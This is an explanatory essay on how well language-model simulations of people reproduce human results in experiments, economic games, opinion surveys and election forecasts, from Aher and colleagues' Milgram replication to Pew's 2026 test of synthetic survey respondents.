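The new wording rules out word-for-word copying, but the plot is still Milgram's, with an authority figure, a harmless-sounding purpose and a victim who goes quiet. Aher and colleagues accept that some similarity is unavoidable in a test of the same behaviour. No human has taken part in this version, so there is no human result to compare with the 75 percent. The classifier made mistakes here too, ending at least three records early even though they finish with the participant pressing the button. In another, Mr. Tran "breaks character" and says that he no longer wants to submerge the driver because it seems cruel, so in that run, at least, the model was writing about somebody acting a part.

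### Is it wrong to simulate cruelty?

Milgram's experiment drew strong ethical criticism. Milgram deceived his participants, did not clearly tell them they could leave, and put them under enough stress to cause seizures. The shocks were fake, so the people harmed were the ones giving them.

The simulation has the same structure. The learner is only a series of fixed lines that the program inserts, while the model writes the participant's distress. In one record, the participant, Mr. Lopez, starts sweating and shaking, then panics, then becomes hysterical. If a simulation like this could hurt anyone inside it, it would hurt the participant, not the learner.

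Aher and colleagues mention a debate about whether it is wrong to torture simulated agents but do not take a side. In 2023 they knew of no law or ethics-board policy against it. They also raise the concern that unpleasant simulations may harm the people who write and read them, whether or not a model can feel anything. They think there may be Turing experiments that nobody should run, even if the results would be accurate.

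Some questions are too dangerous to study with people. The paper's example is what to say to someone who is suicidal, since a trial that gave some people the wrong message would lead to deaths. The paper suggests that a sufficiently faithful model might one day help researchers design safer trials. But without human results to check it against, nobody could be sure that the model was faithful enough, and a wrong answer about suicide could do more harm than no answer.

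### A crowd in which everyone knows the answer

In 1907 Francis Galton reported on 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses covered a range of 74 pounds, yet the median guess was only 9 pounds out. People call this the wisdom of crowds, and it depends on people making different mistakes. For $n$ guesses $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$, and a true value $t$,

$$(\bar{x} - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

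In words, the squared error of the average guess equals the typical squared error of one person minus the spread of the guesses. Suppose an ox weighs 1,200 pounds and three people guess 1,100, 1,180 and 1,290. They are wrong by 100, 20 and 90 pounds, but their average of 1,190 is wrong by only 10. If all three had guessed 1,120, the average would be wrong by 80 pounds, just like each of them. (Galton used the median, but that doesn't help either if everyone makes the same mistake.)

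Aher and colleagues took five general-knowledge questions from Moussaïd and colleagues' 2013 study of 52 people and added five of their own. They put each question to 1,500 simulated participants. They wrote in the prompt that the participant could not look anything up and should make a best guess if unsure.

The table gives the median answer to each of the five published questions, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets. A range of 0 means that at least half of the participants gave the same number. The davinci model is the largest version of GPT-3 without post-training.

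| Question | Correct answer | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| 100°C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) | 687 (0) |
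| Speed of sound in air, metres per second | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) | 340 (0) |

The human crowd's median estimate was 420 degrees too low for the melting point of aluminium, and its median for the length of a year on Mars was the length of a year on Earth. An accurate simulation would reproduce these errors. With text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, however, most simulated participants gave the exact answer to all ten questions, including the melting point of gold and the speed of light to nine digits. GPT-4 did the same, except that it rounded the speeds of sound and light. Aher and colleagues call this the hyper-accuracy distortion.

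Smaller models made errors that people don't make. The median answer from text-curie-001 was that an adult has six bones. Text-davinci-002 fell somewhere in between. On the Mars question it came very close to the human crowd, with a median of 366 and an interquartile range of 322. But most of its simulated participants gave the correct melting point of aluminium, and most said that a dog has 38 chromosomes, when the correct number is 78. The shared wrong answer about dogs shows that simulated answers can vary too little even when the model doesn't know too much.

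A surname gives the model little evidence that a person is ignorant, but a more informative description may not solve the problem. Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about Alice, a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to get to the moon. Alice has overheard that it is 238,900 miles away and, using her fingers and toes, correctly works out that the journey would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days, at 60 miles per hour. This is one story, and GPT-4 was writing fiction, but Alice would be a poor guide for anyone designing lessons for five-year-olds.

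### Did post-training cause it?

Aher and colleagues suspected post-training, because developers use it to make models more truthful. A model that has learned to give correct answers as an assistant may keep giving them when it is supposed to answer as Ms. Huang.

To test this, they ran the questions on davinci, on text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, which they presumed had received increasing amounts of post-training, and on ChatGPT and GPT-4. The distortion was stronger in the later models. The original davinci's answers varied widely on every question, although their medians were often far from the human ones.

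This fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it. OpenAI had not released the details of these models, so how much post-training each one had was a guess, and the models may have differed in other ways, such as their training data. A newer model may simply have learned more facts. A proper test would compare a single base model before and after post-training, on the same questions and names, and check that both versions answer correctly when asked directly. If only the post-trained version gave those correct answers for every participant, post-training would be the likely cause.

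The published figures stop at GPT-4 in 2023, so they don't show how strong the distortion is in the models of late 2026. Newer models can recall at least as many facts, so they have at least as much to leave out when they simulate an ordinary person.

### The same game with later models

Later economic games did not support the idea that better models simulate people better, although the first three experiments had made this a reasonable expectation.

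Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 play six games, 30 times in each role. They compared the choices with those of 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played on a teaching platform. In the Ultimatum Game, GPT-4 always proposed an even split. As the responder, it most often set $1 as the least it would accept, which fewer than a fifth of the people did. A smaller group of its answers set the minimum at $50, an even split, which was close to the most common human answer.

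GPT-4 therefore behaved less like a human in this role than text-davinci-002, although it was much more capable. The difference may come partly from the prompt. Aher and colleagues had the model complete a story about Ms. Huang, while Mei and colleagues asked the chatbot what it would do itself. When Mei and colleagues told GPT-4 to play a mathematician, it usually accepted $1, and when they told it to play a legislator, it usually held out for $50. GPT-4 demanded more on average when they mentioned the proposer's gender, but which gender they mentioned made no difference. The large gap between men and women in text-davinci-002 did not reappear.

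Mei and colleagues nevertheless concluded that GPT-4 passed a kind of Turing test. They drew one choice at random from the chatbot and one from the human data, then checked which was more common among people. GPT-4 won or tied more often than a randomly chosen person did. The test rewards typical choices, and they point out that a chatbot that always made the most common human choice would win or tie every time, even though no group of people behaves like that. Such a chatbot should fail a Turing experiment, because its simulated sample would be one person repeated.

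The chatbots were also kinder than people. In the first round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, GPT-4 cooperated 92 percent of the time and people 45 percent. Mei and colleagues then looked for the value of $b$ that best explained each player's choices across the games, assuming that the player wanted to maximise

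$$b \times \text{own payoff} + (1 - b) \times \text{partner's payoff}$$

A purely selfish player has $b = 1$. The best fit was 0.6 for people and 0.5 for both chatbots, which means the chatbots gave the partner's money as much weight as their own. People were much harder to predict with any single value, because some were generous and some were not.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found a similar mixture of generosity and meekness in Gemma-7B, a small model from Google. It offered close to half the money and accepted almost any positive offer. They describe this with a standard formula from economics, in which a responder who gets less than the proposer values the deal at

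$$U = x_{\text{own}} - \alpha\,(x_{\text{other}} - x_{\text{own}})$$

$\alpha$ measures how much the responder minds being behind. Typical human values are 0.6 to 1.0. At 0.6, an offer of $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.6, so the responder prefers to reject it and get nothing. The estimate for Gemma is 0.454, but this doesn't fit well with its choices, because at that value the same offer is worth about −0.7 and Gemma should have rejected it too. The choices are better evidence than the estimate, and they suggest that unfairness affected Gemma's decisions much less than it affects people's. Telling Gemma the players' gender changed its acceptance threshold only slightly, from about $1.46 for women to $1.52 for men.

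Models can correctly reproduce how a change affects behavior even if they get the baseline wrong. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used prompts to put reasoning models in an emotional state, then tested them on unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game. Most rejected more offers when the state was sadness or disgust, as people have done in earlier experiments. But the paper cautions that the models may have learned these effects from descriptions of the research, because the game is so widely studied.

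### A less famous game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) avoids famous experiments by using a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the opponent earns a bonus. Asking for 20 is the safe choice. A player who expects that should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the number shows how many steps ahead someone is thinking. People most often choose 17, which is three steps down from 20.

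Between February and April 2024, the researchers ran eight models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families 1,000 times each and compared the answers with those of 108 people. None of the models matched the human distribution. The answers of the advanced models other than GPT-3.5 varied less than people's and were mostly 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5's answers varied more than people's. GPT-4 was newer and stronger than GPT-3.5, but its answers reflected fewer steps of thinking ahead.

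Gao and colleagues also changed the rules to see whether the models would react as people do. In one version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. This makes 20 more attractive, and people respond by choosing 19 more often. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers. Claude 3 Sonnet moved towards 19 as people do, but its reasoning became deeper on average while people's became shallower. In another version, asking for less than 20 costs a fixed amount whatever the other player does. People play this version much as they play the original. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did too, but they gave the same answers in all three versions, so their agreement with people here is weak evidence that they were following the game.

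When asked to explain their choices, the models sometimes gave odd reasons. Claude 3 Opus gave fairness to the other player as its reason for choosing high numbers. Both Claude models sometimes misread the rules, treating the bonus as a reward for asking for one shekel more. GPT-4 gave avoiding losses as its reason for choosing 19, yet it didn't choose a lower number in the version where the loss was fixed. A model's account of its own reasoning is not always reliable, but these answers suggest that at least some of the mismatch came from misunderstanding a very simple game.

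Finally, Gao and colleagues recruited 143 Americans to play the game and gave the models personas based on each person's age, gender, race, education, income, religion, and marital and employment status. These personas were far more detailed than the titles and surnames Aher and colleagues had used, but they made the models' answers no more varied and no closer to those of people.

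## Do demographic personas answer surveys as real groups do?

Gao and colleagues' detailed personas did not make models play the shekel game more like people. Such personas should work better in opinion surveys, because party and religion predict how someone votes much better than how many steps ahead they think in a game, and because the training text contains a lot of writing about which Americans support what.

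### How to build a silicon sample

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many*. They started from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters that runs around each presidential election. They turned each respondent's answers about race, gender, age, party, ideology, churchgoing and interest in politics into a short first-person text. A shortened version might read: "I am a 58-year-old woman. I go to church every week. Politically, I am a Democrat. In 2016, I voted for". GPT-3 then gave a probability for each candidate's name, much as in the k-choice prompt. Averaging these probabilities over all respondents gives the simulated election result.

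In the Main Street example, a model without a persona averaged the answers of drivers and walkers, and the result depended on the weight it gave each group. For a real population, those weights are usually wrong because some kinds of people write far more of the internet than others. Suppose half of all voters go to church, and 60 percent of churchgoers and 30 percent of other voters support a policy. True support is 45 percent. If churchgoers wrote only a fifth of the training text, the model without personas would give 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36 percent, even if its estimate for each group were right. Silicon sampling takes the weights from the survey and uses the model only to estimate how people with each background would answer.

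Real backgrounds also combine traits in realistic proportions, so the sample includes the right number of elderly Democrats who go to church every week. Each simulated participant has a human counterpart whose answer the researcher can look up. But a perfect mix of churchgoers and others won't correct the model's error if it is wrong about how churchgoers vote.

### Algorithmic fidelity and the first results

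Argyle and colleagues use the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They set four criteria for it:

1. Readers can't tell the generated answers from human ones.
2. Readers can work out the persona's background and attitudes from the answers (backward continuity).
3. The answers follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
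4. Backgrounds, opinions and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data (pattern correspondence).

A caricature could meet the second and third criteria, because a simulated Republican who gives every stereotypically Republican answer is easy to recognise, and those answers follow naturally from the persona. Only the fourth criterion would exclude the caricature, so it matters most for anyone who wants to learn about real groups.

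For the first criterion, GPT-3 and real people listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans, and paid readers guessed who had written each list. The readers judged about 61 percent of GPT-3's lists and about 62 percent of the human lists to be written by people.

The best-known test is the vote prediction. The table gives the Republican candidate's share of the two-party vote among ANES respondents and their simulated counterparts.

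| Election | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

GPT-3's training data ended before the 2020 election, so it can't have been repeating the result. It also matched individual respondents' votes nearly nine times in ten. It did much worse for people who leaned towards neither party, matching their votes only about half the time in 2020.

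Predicting nine in ten votes is less impressive than it sounds, because the persona included the respondent's party. Most American partisans vote for their own party's candidate, so party alone would have been enough to predict most of these votes. The exception for independents fits this explanation. Argyle and colleagues also ran a test that was harder to pass with a single rule. They took a dozen survey answers, had GPT-3 predict each one from the other eleven, and found that the associations between them were about as strong as in the human data.

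### Whose opinions does a model express by default?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) first asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs for their opinions without giving them a persona. The 1,498 multiple-choice questions came from the Pew Research Center, a non-profit polling organisation. The researchers then compared the models' answers with those of the US public as a whole and of 60 groups within it.

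To compare two sets of answers, they calculated the Wasserstein distance $W$, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one set into the other. For a question with $N$ options in order, the alignment is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

If everyone in a group chooses the first of four options and the model always chooses the second, the model's answers are all one step from the group's, out of a possible three, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

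On this measure, the models were about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. Text-davinci-003's answers gave President Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, which he didn't have even among liberals. When Santurkar and colleagues asked the models to answer as a member of a particular group, the answers moved only modestly towards that group's, and each model still tended to represent the same groups badly.

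### Good averages, wrong relationships

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT on personas from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES). The personas rated social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Their average ratings were close to those of the human respondents, but individual ratings varied much less among the personas than among the humans.

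The simulation also failed when used for regression, the most common use of such data in political science. Regressions estimate how much warmer or colder people become towards a group as one characteristic changes and the others stay fixed. Of the coefficients estimated from ChatGPT's answers, 48 percent differed significantly from the human ones. About a third of those had the opposite sign, so a characteristic that made real people warmer made simulated people colder. The match was worse when the personas left out party and ideology. Bisbee and colleagues found that the match also changed with small differences in wording and over a three-month period.

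An average can survive errors like these because they cancel. Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and 40 percent of one and 60 percent of the other support a policy. In a simulation, the figures are 30 and 70 percent. The topline, which is the overall percentage for the whole sample, is correct:

$$\frac{40 + 60}{2} = \frac{30 + 70}{2} = 50$$

Yet the simulation is off by 10 points for each group, and it puts the gap between them at 40 points instead of 20. The overall figure is right only because the groups are the same size, so the two errors cancel. In a town where the second group makes up 80 percent of residents, true support is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 56 percent, while the simulation gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 62 percent. A researcher who had checked the method only against the national figure would overestimate the town's support by 6 points without knowing it.

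Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has tested simulated respondents in a series of reports. According to *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), the first report found that the simulated overall results were within four points of the human figures on frequently asked political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest groups.

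All three early academic studies used models that are now obsolete, so a reader might expect 2026 models to be free of these problems.

### Pew's test in 2026

The most thorough recent test suggests that demographic personas do not answer surveys as real groups do. In *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) simulated each respondent to three surveys of Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of Americans who take its polls. They concluded that the simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

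The personas in Pew's test were more detailed than those of Argyle and colleagues. Each one combined a real respondent's demographic information with that person's earlier answers to questions that Pew uses to sort people into political types, according to *Pew test finds AI survey stand-ins miss public opinion by 12 points* (2026), from the news site Fingerlakes1.com. The simulated respondents then got the same questions as their human counterparts, in the same order and language. Because each persona was based on one of the human respondents, a difference in the make-up of the two samples can't explain the errors.

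Over nearly 300 questions, the average error was 12 percentage points. The error exceeded 15 points on about 28 percent of the questions, and 40 points for some individual answer options. When opinion is evenly divided, a random sample of 1,000 people would be off by about 1.3 points on average from chance alone. Real polls have other errors too, but an error of 12 points can make a minority view look like a majority view.

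The simulation overestimated Trump's job approval and missed its decline, putting it at 46 percent in both January and April 2026, when the human figures were 37 and 34 percent. This should have been an easy question, since pollsters ask it constantly and the personas contained so much about politics. The simulated Democrats were fairly accurate, but the simulation missed a drop in approval among Republicans.

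Other errors were larger, as the Fingerlakes1.com report shows:

| Question | Group | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration officers should be allowed to cover their faces at work | Republicans | 35% | 67% |
| Favourable view of Israel | Republicans and those who lean Republican | over 90% | 58% |
| Billionaires are bad for the country | Democrats and those who lean Democratic | at least 80% | 45% |
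| At least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | Hispanic adults | 97% | 42% |

In each of the last three rows, the simulation exaggerated a view or habit that people associate with the group until it was nearly universal. Smith and colleagues describe this as a general tendency, along with exaggerated differences between demographic groups. In the first row, by contrast, the simulated Republicans were much less supportive of the officers than real ones. A researcher therefore can't correct the results simply by shrinking every group towards the average.

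The simulation also exaggerated agreement on new subjects. Among respondents who had heard of data centres, nearly all the simulated ones said the centres were bad for home energy costs, the environment and nearby residents' quality of life. The shares among real respondents ranged from 41 to 53 percent.

It was particularly weak for people who had not attended college and for those who rarely or never used the internet. If a model learns about groups from what they write, as Andreas's account implies, it should have learned least about these people. They are also hard to reach with online surveys, which makes simulating them tempting but leaves fewer human answers to check the simulation against.

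Pew had already taken a position in this debate. Two days before the report appeared, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is* that real people answer all of Pew's surveys and that it does not model synthetic public opinion. A company that builds simulations might have spent longer tuning the prompts. But Pew gave the method better information than most users would have, and errors of 30 or 40 points are a lot for better prompts to fix.

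Verasight's experiments gave partly different results on the same approval question. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that one system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Some systems can therefore estimate approval accurately while others can't, and accuracy on approval doesn't guarantee accuracy on other questions. This is a problem for the method because researchers have the least need to simulate answers to questions that are already widely polled.

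### Does the model beat a lookup table?

Even a large error might be acceptable if no simpler method did better. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares language models with one such method, a table of the most common answer among real people of each demographic type. For a 40-year-old woman with a degree, the table predicts the answer that such women gave most often.

The study used ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes on matters such as trust and gender roles, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The tables were built from the answers of people outside the test, so no respondent's own answer could help predict it.

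On the American questions, the language models at best tied with the table, and all four did worse than standard statistical methods that learn from the same demographic data. On the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. The gap remained when near misses received partial credit and when the models were scored on their probabilities instead of single answers.

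This comparison is arguably unfair to simulation when nobody has asked the question before, because the table requires human answers to that question and the point of a simulation is to do without them. But for a familiar survey, the table already exists and is cheaper than a simulation. The table's need for human answers also doesn't explain why the models do so much worse than the table on values that people have written about for centuries.

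The reply has no force at all against the second finding, which is about the relationship between groups and opinions. Chen and colleagues measured what share of the variation in answers comes from differences between groups:

$$\frac{\text{variance between group averages}}{\text{total variance of the answers}}$$

A share of 0 means all groups have the same average, and 1 means a person's group completely determines the answer. In the earlier example with groups at 40 and 60 percent, the group averages are each 0.1 away from 0.5, so their variance is 0.01. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer with a 50 percent topline is 0.25, which makes the share 4 percent. When the simulation doubles the gap by moving the groups to 30 and 70 percent, the share quadruples to 16 percent.

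Political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67 percent in the simulations. If two equal-sized groups answered a yes-or-no question, 1.5 percent would correspond to support of 44 percent in one group and 56 percent in the other, while 67 percent would correspond to 9 and 91 percent. Chen and colleagues found that the simulations exaggerated group differences for nearly every combination of question and group. The larger models exaggerated them at least as much as the 8-billion-parameter model, and often more.

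They also worked out how much someone would lose by using the simulation to choose which group to target with a product or campaign. The simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too wide, and the models picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. Because the gaps between real groups are small, picking the wrong group probably does little harm. But a team that trusts a gap exaggerated fourfold may spend heavily to target a group that barely differs from the others.

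The simulations matched the overall distribution of answers reasonably well but failed on individuals and groups. A company that checked only the overall distribution would have approved them. These results apply to personas made from demographic details, and Chen and colleagues make no claim about richer personas or models trained on survey data.

### Do the answers hang together?

Many surveys use several questions to measure one thing. To measure how engaged people are in their work, for example, a psychologist might ask whether they feel energetic at work, whether time passes quickly there, and whether they find the job meaningful. Together these questions form a scale, and each question is called an item. If the scale works, people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, because all the items reflect engagement. The total score should also relate to other things, such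 as job performance, in the way theory predicts.

Psychologists measure the first property with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. When all the items vary equally, it depends on only the number of items $k$ and the average correlation $r$ between them:

$$\alpha = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Five items with an average correlation of 0.4 have an alpha of 2/2.6 = 0.77, which is typical of a good short scale. If the correlation were 0.8, alpha would be 4/4.2 = 0.95. A simulation with an alpha of 0.95 is wrong if the human figure is 0.77, even though a higher alpha usually suggests a better scale. Real people are inconsistent and can find their work both meaningful and exhausting. A simulated employee who is positive about everything doesn't reproduce that inconsistency.

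*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compares the survey answers of 37 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with those of 263 Lithuanian employees. The employees filled in a 68-item questionnaire in spring 2020 about organisational change, engagement and their own performance. The models received profiles of real respondents and completed the same questionnaire. Lithuanian has fewer than three million native speakers, so the models had less text to learn from than they would for an American survey.

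A single score combined six aspects of similarity, including the spread of the answers, the correlations between them and the differences between demographic groups. The best model scored 0.81, while the real answers of the 100 people whose profiles it had used scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that imitates how often each answer occurs and which answers go together, scored 0.82. It contains no language model and does not use the meaning of the questions, but like the lookup table, it needs other people's answers to the same questionnaire.

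The relationships between attitudes, engagement and performance usually had the right direction in the simulated data, but each simulated employee's answers varied too little. The standard deviation of one person's answers across the questionnaire was 0.79 for simulated employees and 1.19 for real people, on items that mostly used a five-point scale. A simple classifier could tell almost any simulated sample from the human one.

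Two further tests suggest how such data could mislead a psychologist. In the first, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a statistical model to data from simulated employees and used it to predict the answers of real ones. The average $R^2$ was −0.14, compared with 0.28 for a model fitted to human data. A negative value means that the predictions were worse than giving everyone the average. In the second, they examined seven indirect effects, in which one attitude might influence another through a third, that were not detectable in the human data. Four of these were statistically significant in the simulated data, and a psychologist relying on it would have published them as discoveries. Some of the four may be real, because a sample of 263 people could miss a weak effect.

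The audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a closer match to real group differences than Pew or Chen and colleagues had. When only the job level in a profile was switched between ordinary employee and manager, the answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44. Changing the gender moved the answers by only 0.06. The human differences are rough estimates because so few people were surveyed, but the audit shows no sign of the extreme exaggeration found in the American surveys. This may be because attitudes to a reorganisation at work are less tied to identity than views on billionaires or Israel.

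### Forecasting the 2026 Senate elections

Elections have an advantage over surveys as a test, because the result does not exist until people vote. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns froze their forecasts for 14 competitive US Senate races five weeks before election day, then compared them with the preliminary results.

They drew 1,000 personas for each state from a detailed population table, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party membership. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol gave the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. They compared the simulated results with averages of real polls from the same day.

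| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the gap between the two parties, so an error of 8.3 points means each party's share was off by about four. This is well below Pew's average error of 12 points, but forecasting a vote from 2024 results and party membership is a much easier task.

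Part of the error was a lean in the same direction across all the races. The wisdom-of-crowds formula also separates this shared lean from the spread of the errors from race to race. That spread is $\sqrt{8.3^2 - 5.7^2}$, or about 6.0 points, for the simulation and $\sqrt{6.4^2 - 3.8^2}$, or about 5.1, for the polls. Removing the shared lean therefore shrinks the polls' advantage from 1.9 points to 0.9. Fourteen races are too few to be confident about a difference that small, and one more correct call would have evened the number of winners called correctly.

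A polling average is also hard to beat, because it combines many surveys and some of their errors cancel. The simulation might have been more accurate than a single ordinary poll in several states. But the personas already contained much information about how each state votes. Comparing the simulation with each state's 2024 result, adjusted for the national change since then, would show how much GPT-6-sol had added.

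Verasight makes its money from human surveys, so it benefits commercially if simulations perform poorly. It also built the simulation it tested, and a company that sells simulated respondents might have built a better one. But the forecasts predate the votes, and Verasight describes its procedure in enough detail for a competitor to try the same test in the next election.

Within the electorate, the simulation got the direction of most demographic divides right but made them too small, the reverse of what Pew found. Its estimates for subgroups correlated at 0.79 with the CNN Voter Poll's. The largest errors were for young voters, independents who lean towards neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 also had trouble with independents, and the difficulty remains after six years of progress in language models. Forecasters of any kind have less information for predicting how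 voters with no party will vote, and these voters often decide close races.

A commercial comparison of online survey panels was more encouraging. According to the trade publication CMOtech Asia, a synthetic audience gave results close to those of the human samples. Michael Muthukrishna, an economic psychologist at New York University and the London School of Economics, called it some of the first solid, large-scale evidence that synthetic audiences can substitute for human samples. The comparison also found that the choice of panel alone could change the conclusions a company would draw. If human samples differ that much, a simulation could be close to them and still be wrong about the public.

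## Can simulated participants predict the results of experiments?

Simulated participants who answer surveys badly might still be useful for predicting the results of experiments, because their estimate of a treatment effect can be right even when the averages for the treatment and control groups are both wrong. In tests from 2025 and 2026, simulated participants usually got the direction of an effect right but often got its size wrong.

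### Two ways to get a prediction

Suppose a town council wants to know whether a leaflet about road deaths would raise support for closing Main Street. In a human experiment, chance decides who reads the leaflet, and then everyone answers the same question. A simulation does the same with personas. The program adds the leaflet to some of the prompts, collects the answers and subtracts one average from the other:

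$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{y}_{\text{leaflet}} - \bar{y}_{\text{no leaflet}}$$

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a simulated experiment can give the wrong result. The simulated sample may contain the wrong mix of people, or the treatment, such as a leaflet, may change a model's answers differently than it would change a person's. They think the second problem may be easier to avoid, because the prompt contains the full text of the treatment.

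Subtracting one condition's simulated average from the other's cancels their errors only if the errors are the same. If the simulated average is wrong by $e_1$ with the leaflet and by $e_0$ without it, the estimated effect is wrong by $e_1 - e_0$. A simulation that is 3 points too high with the leaflet and 3 points too low without it looks realistic, but it turns a true effect of 6 points into an estimate of 12.

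A program can also put the same persona through both conditions, which is impossible with people. However, a model infers what the speaker is like from everything in the prompt, including the treatment. If the persona has just read about road deaths, for example, the model may simulate someone more prone to worry about traffic. Part of the simulated effect would then be a difference between two kinds of people, which random assignment rules out in a human experiment. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) guards against this by building each persona from everything a real respondent saw and answered before the treatment, so the model has less to infer about that person.

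A researcher can also describe the study to the model and ask how many points the leaflet will add. This is direct forecasting, and it isn't a Turing experiment because nobody is simulated. The two methods can give different predictions even with the same model. A model asked for a forecast can take into account that leaflets rarely change many minds, while a simulated resident only reads the leaflet and answers. If each simulated resident is a little too easily persuaded, the predicted effect will be too large.

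### Seventy American survey experiments

The best-known test of simulation is *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in total. The experiments were all preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans in advance. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to the materials, then compared the simulated answers across conditions.

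GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are hard to match because pooling cancels many individual mistakes. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. People and the model must therefore have made partly different errors.

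The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain the whole result. Well-known open-weight models also did well, which matters because a company can change or withdraw a model like GPT-4, preventing other researchers from repeating the work.

The predictions were weaker in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many treatments at once against the same outcome, for example dozens of text messages that all encourage vaccination. GPT-4's correlations were lower here, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Part of the drop may be arithmetic. If the true effects have a standard deviation of $s$, and a model's errors are unrelated to them and have a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation is

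$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

Suppose the model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. In a mixed archive where the true effects have a standard deviation of 6 points, the correlation between predicted and true effects is 6/√52 = 0.83. In a megastudy where the true effects have a standard deviation of only 2 points, it is 2/√20 = 0.45, even though the model's errors are the same size. Similar treatments, such as twenty versions of one message, are therefore harder to rank.

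According to Bickley, accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, with some differences in favour of white and Republican samples. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether the method could be misused to find the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination. A model that refuses to write such posts may still be able to pick the most harmful ones from an existing set.

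### Perfect correlation, wrong size

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, making them around twice as large as they really were. A correlation does not reveal this, as three invented leaflets show:

| Leaflet | Real effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | 2 points |
| B | 2 points | 4 points |
| C | 4 points | 8 points |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, because multiplying every number by the same positive amount leaves a correlation unchanged.

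If the council can afford only one leaflet and wants the most persuasive, the doubling does no harm, because leaflet C raises support the most in both columns. But if printing a leaflet is worth the cost only when it raises support by at least 3 points, the council should print only C. If it relied on the simulation, it would print B as well.

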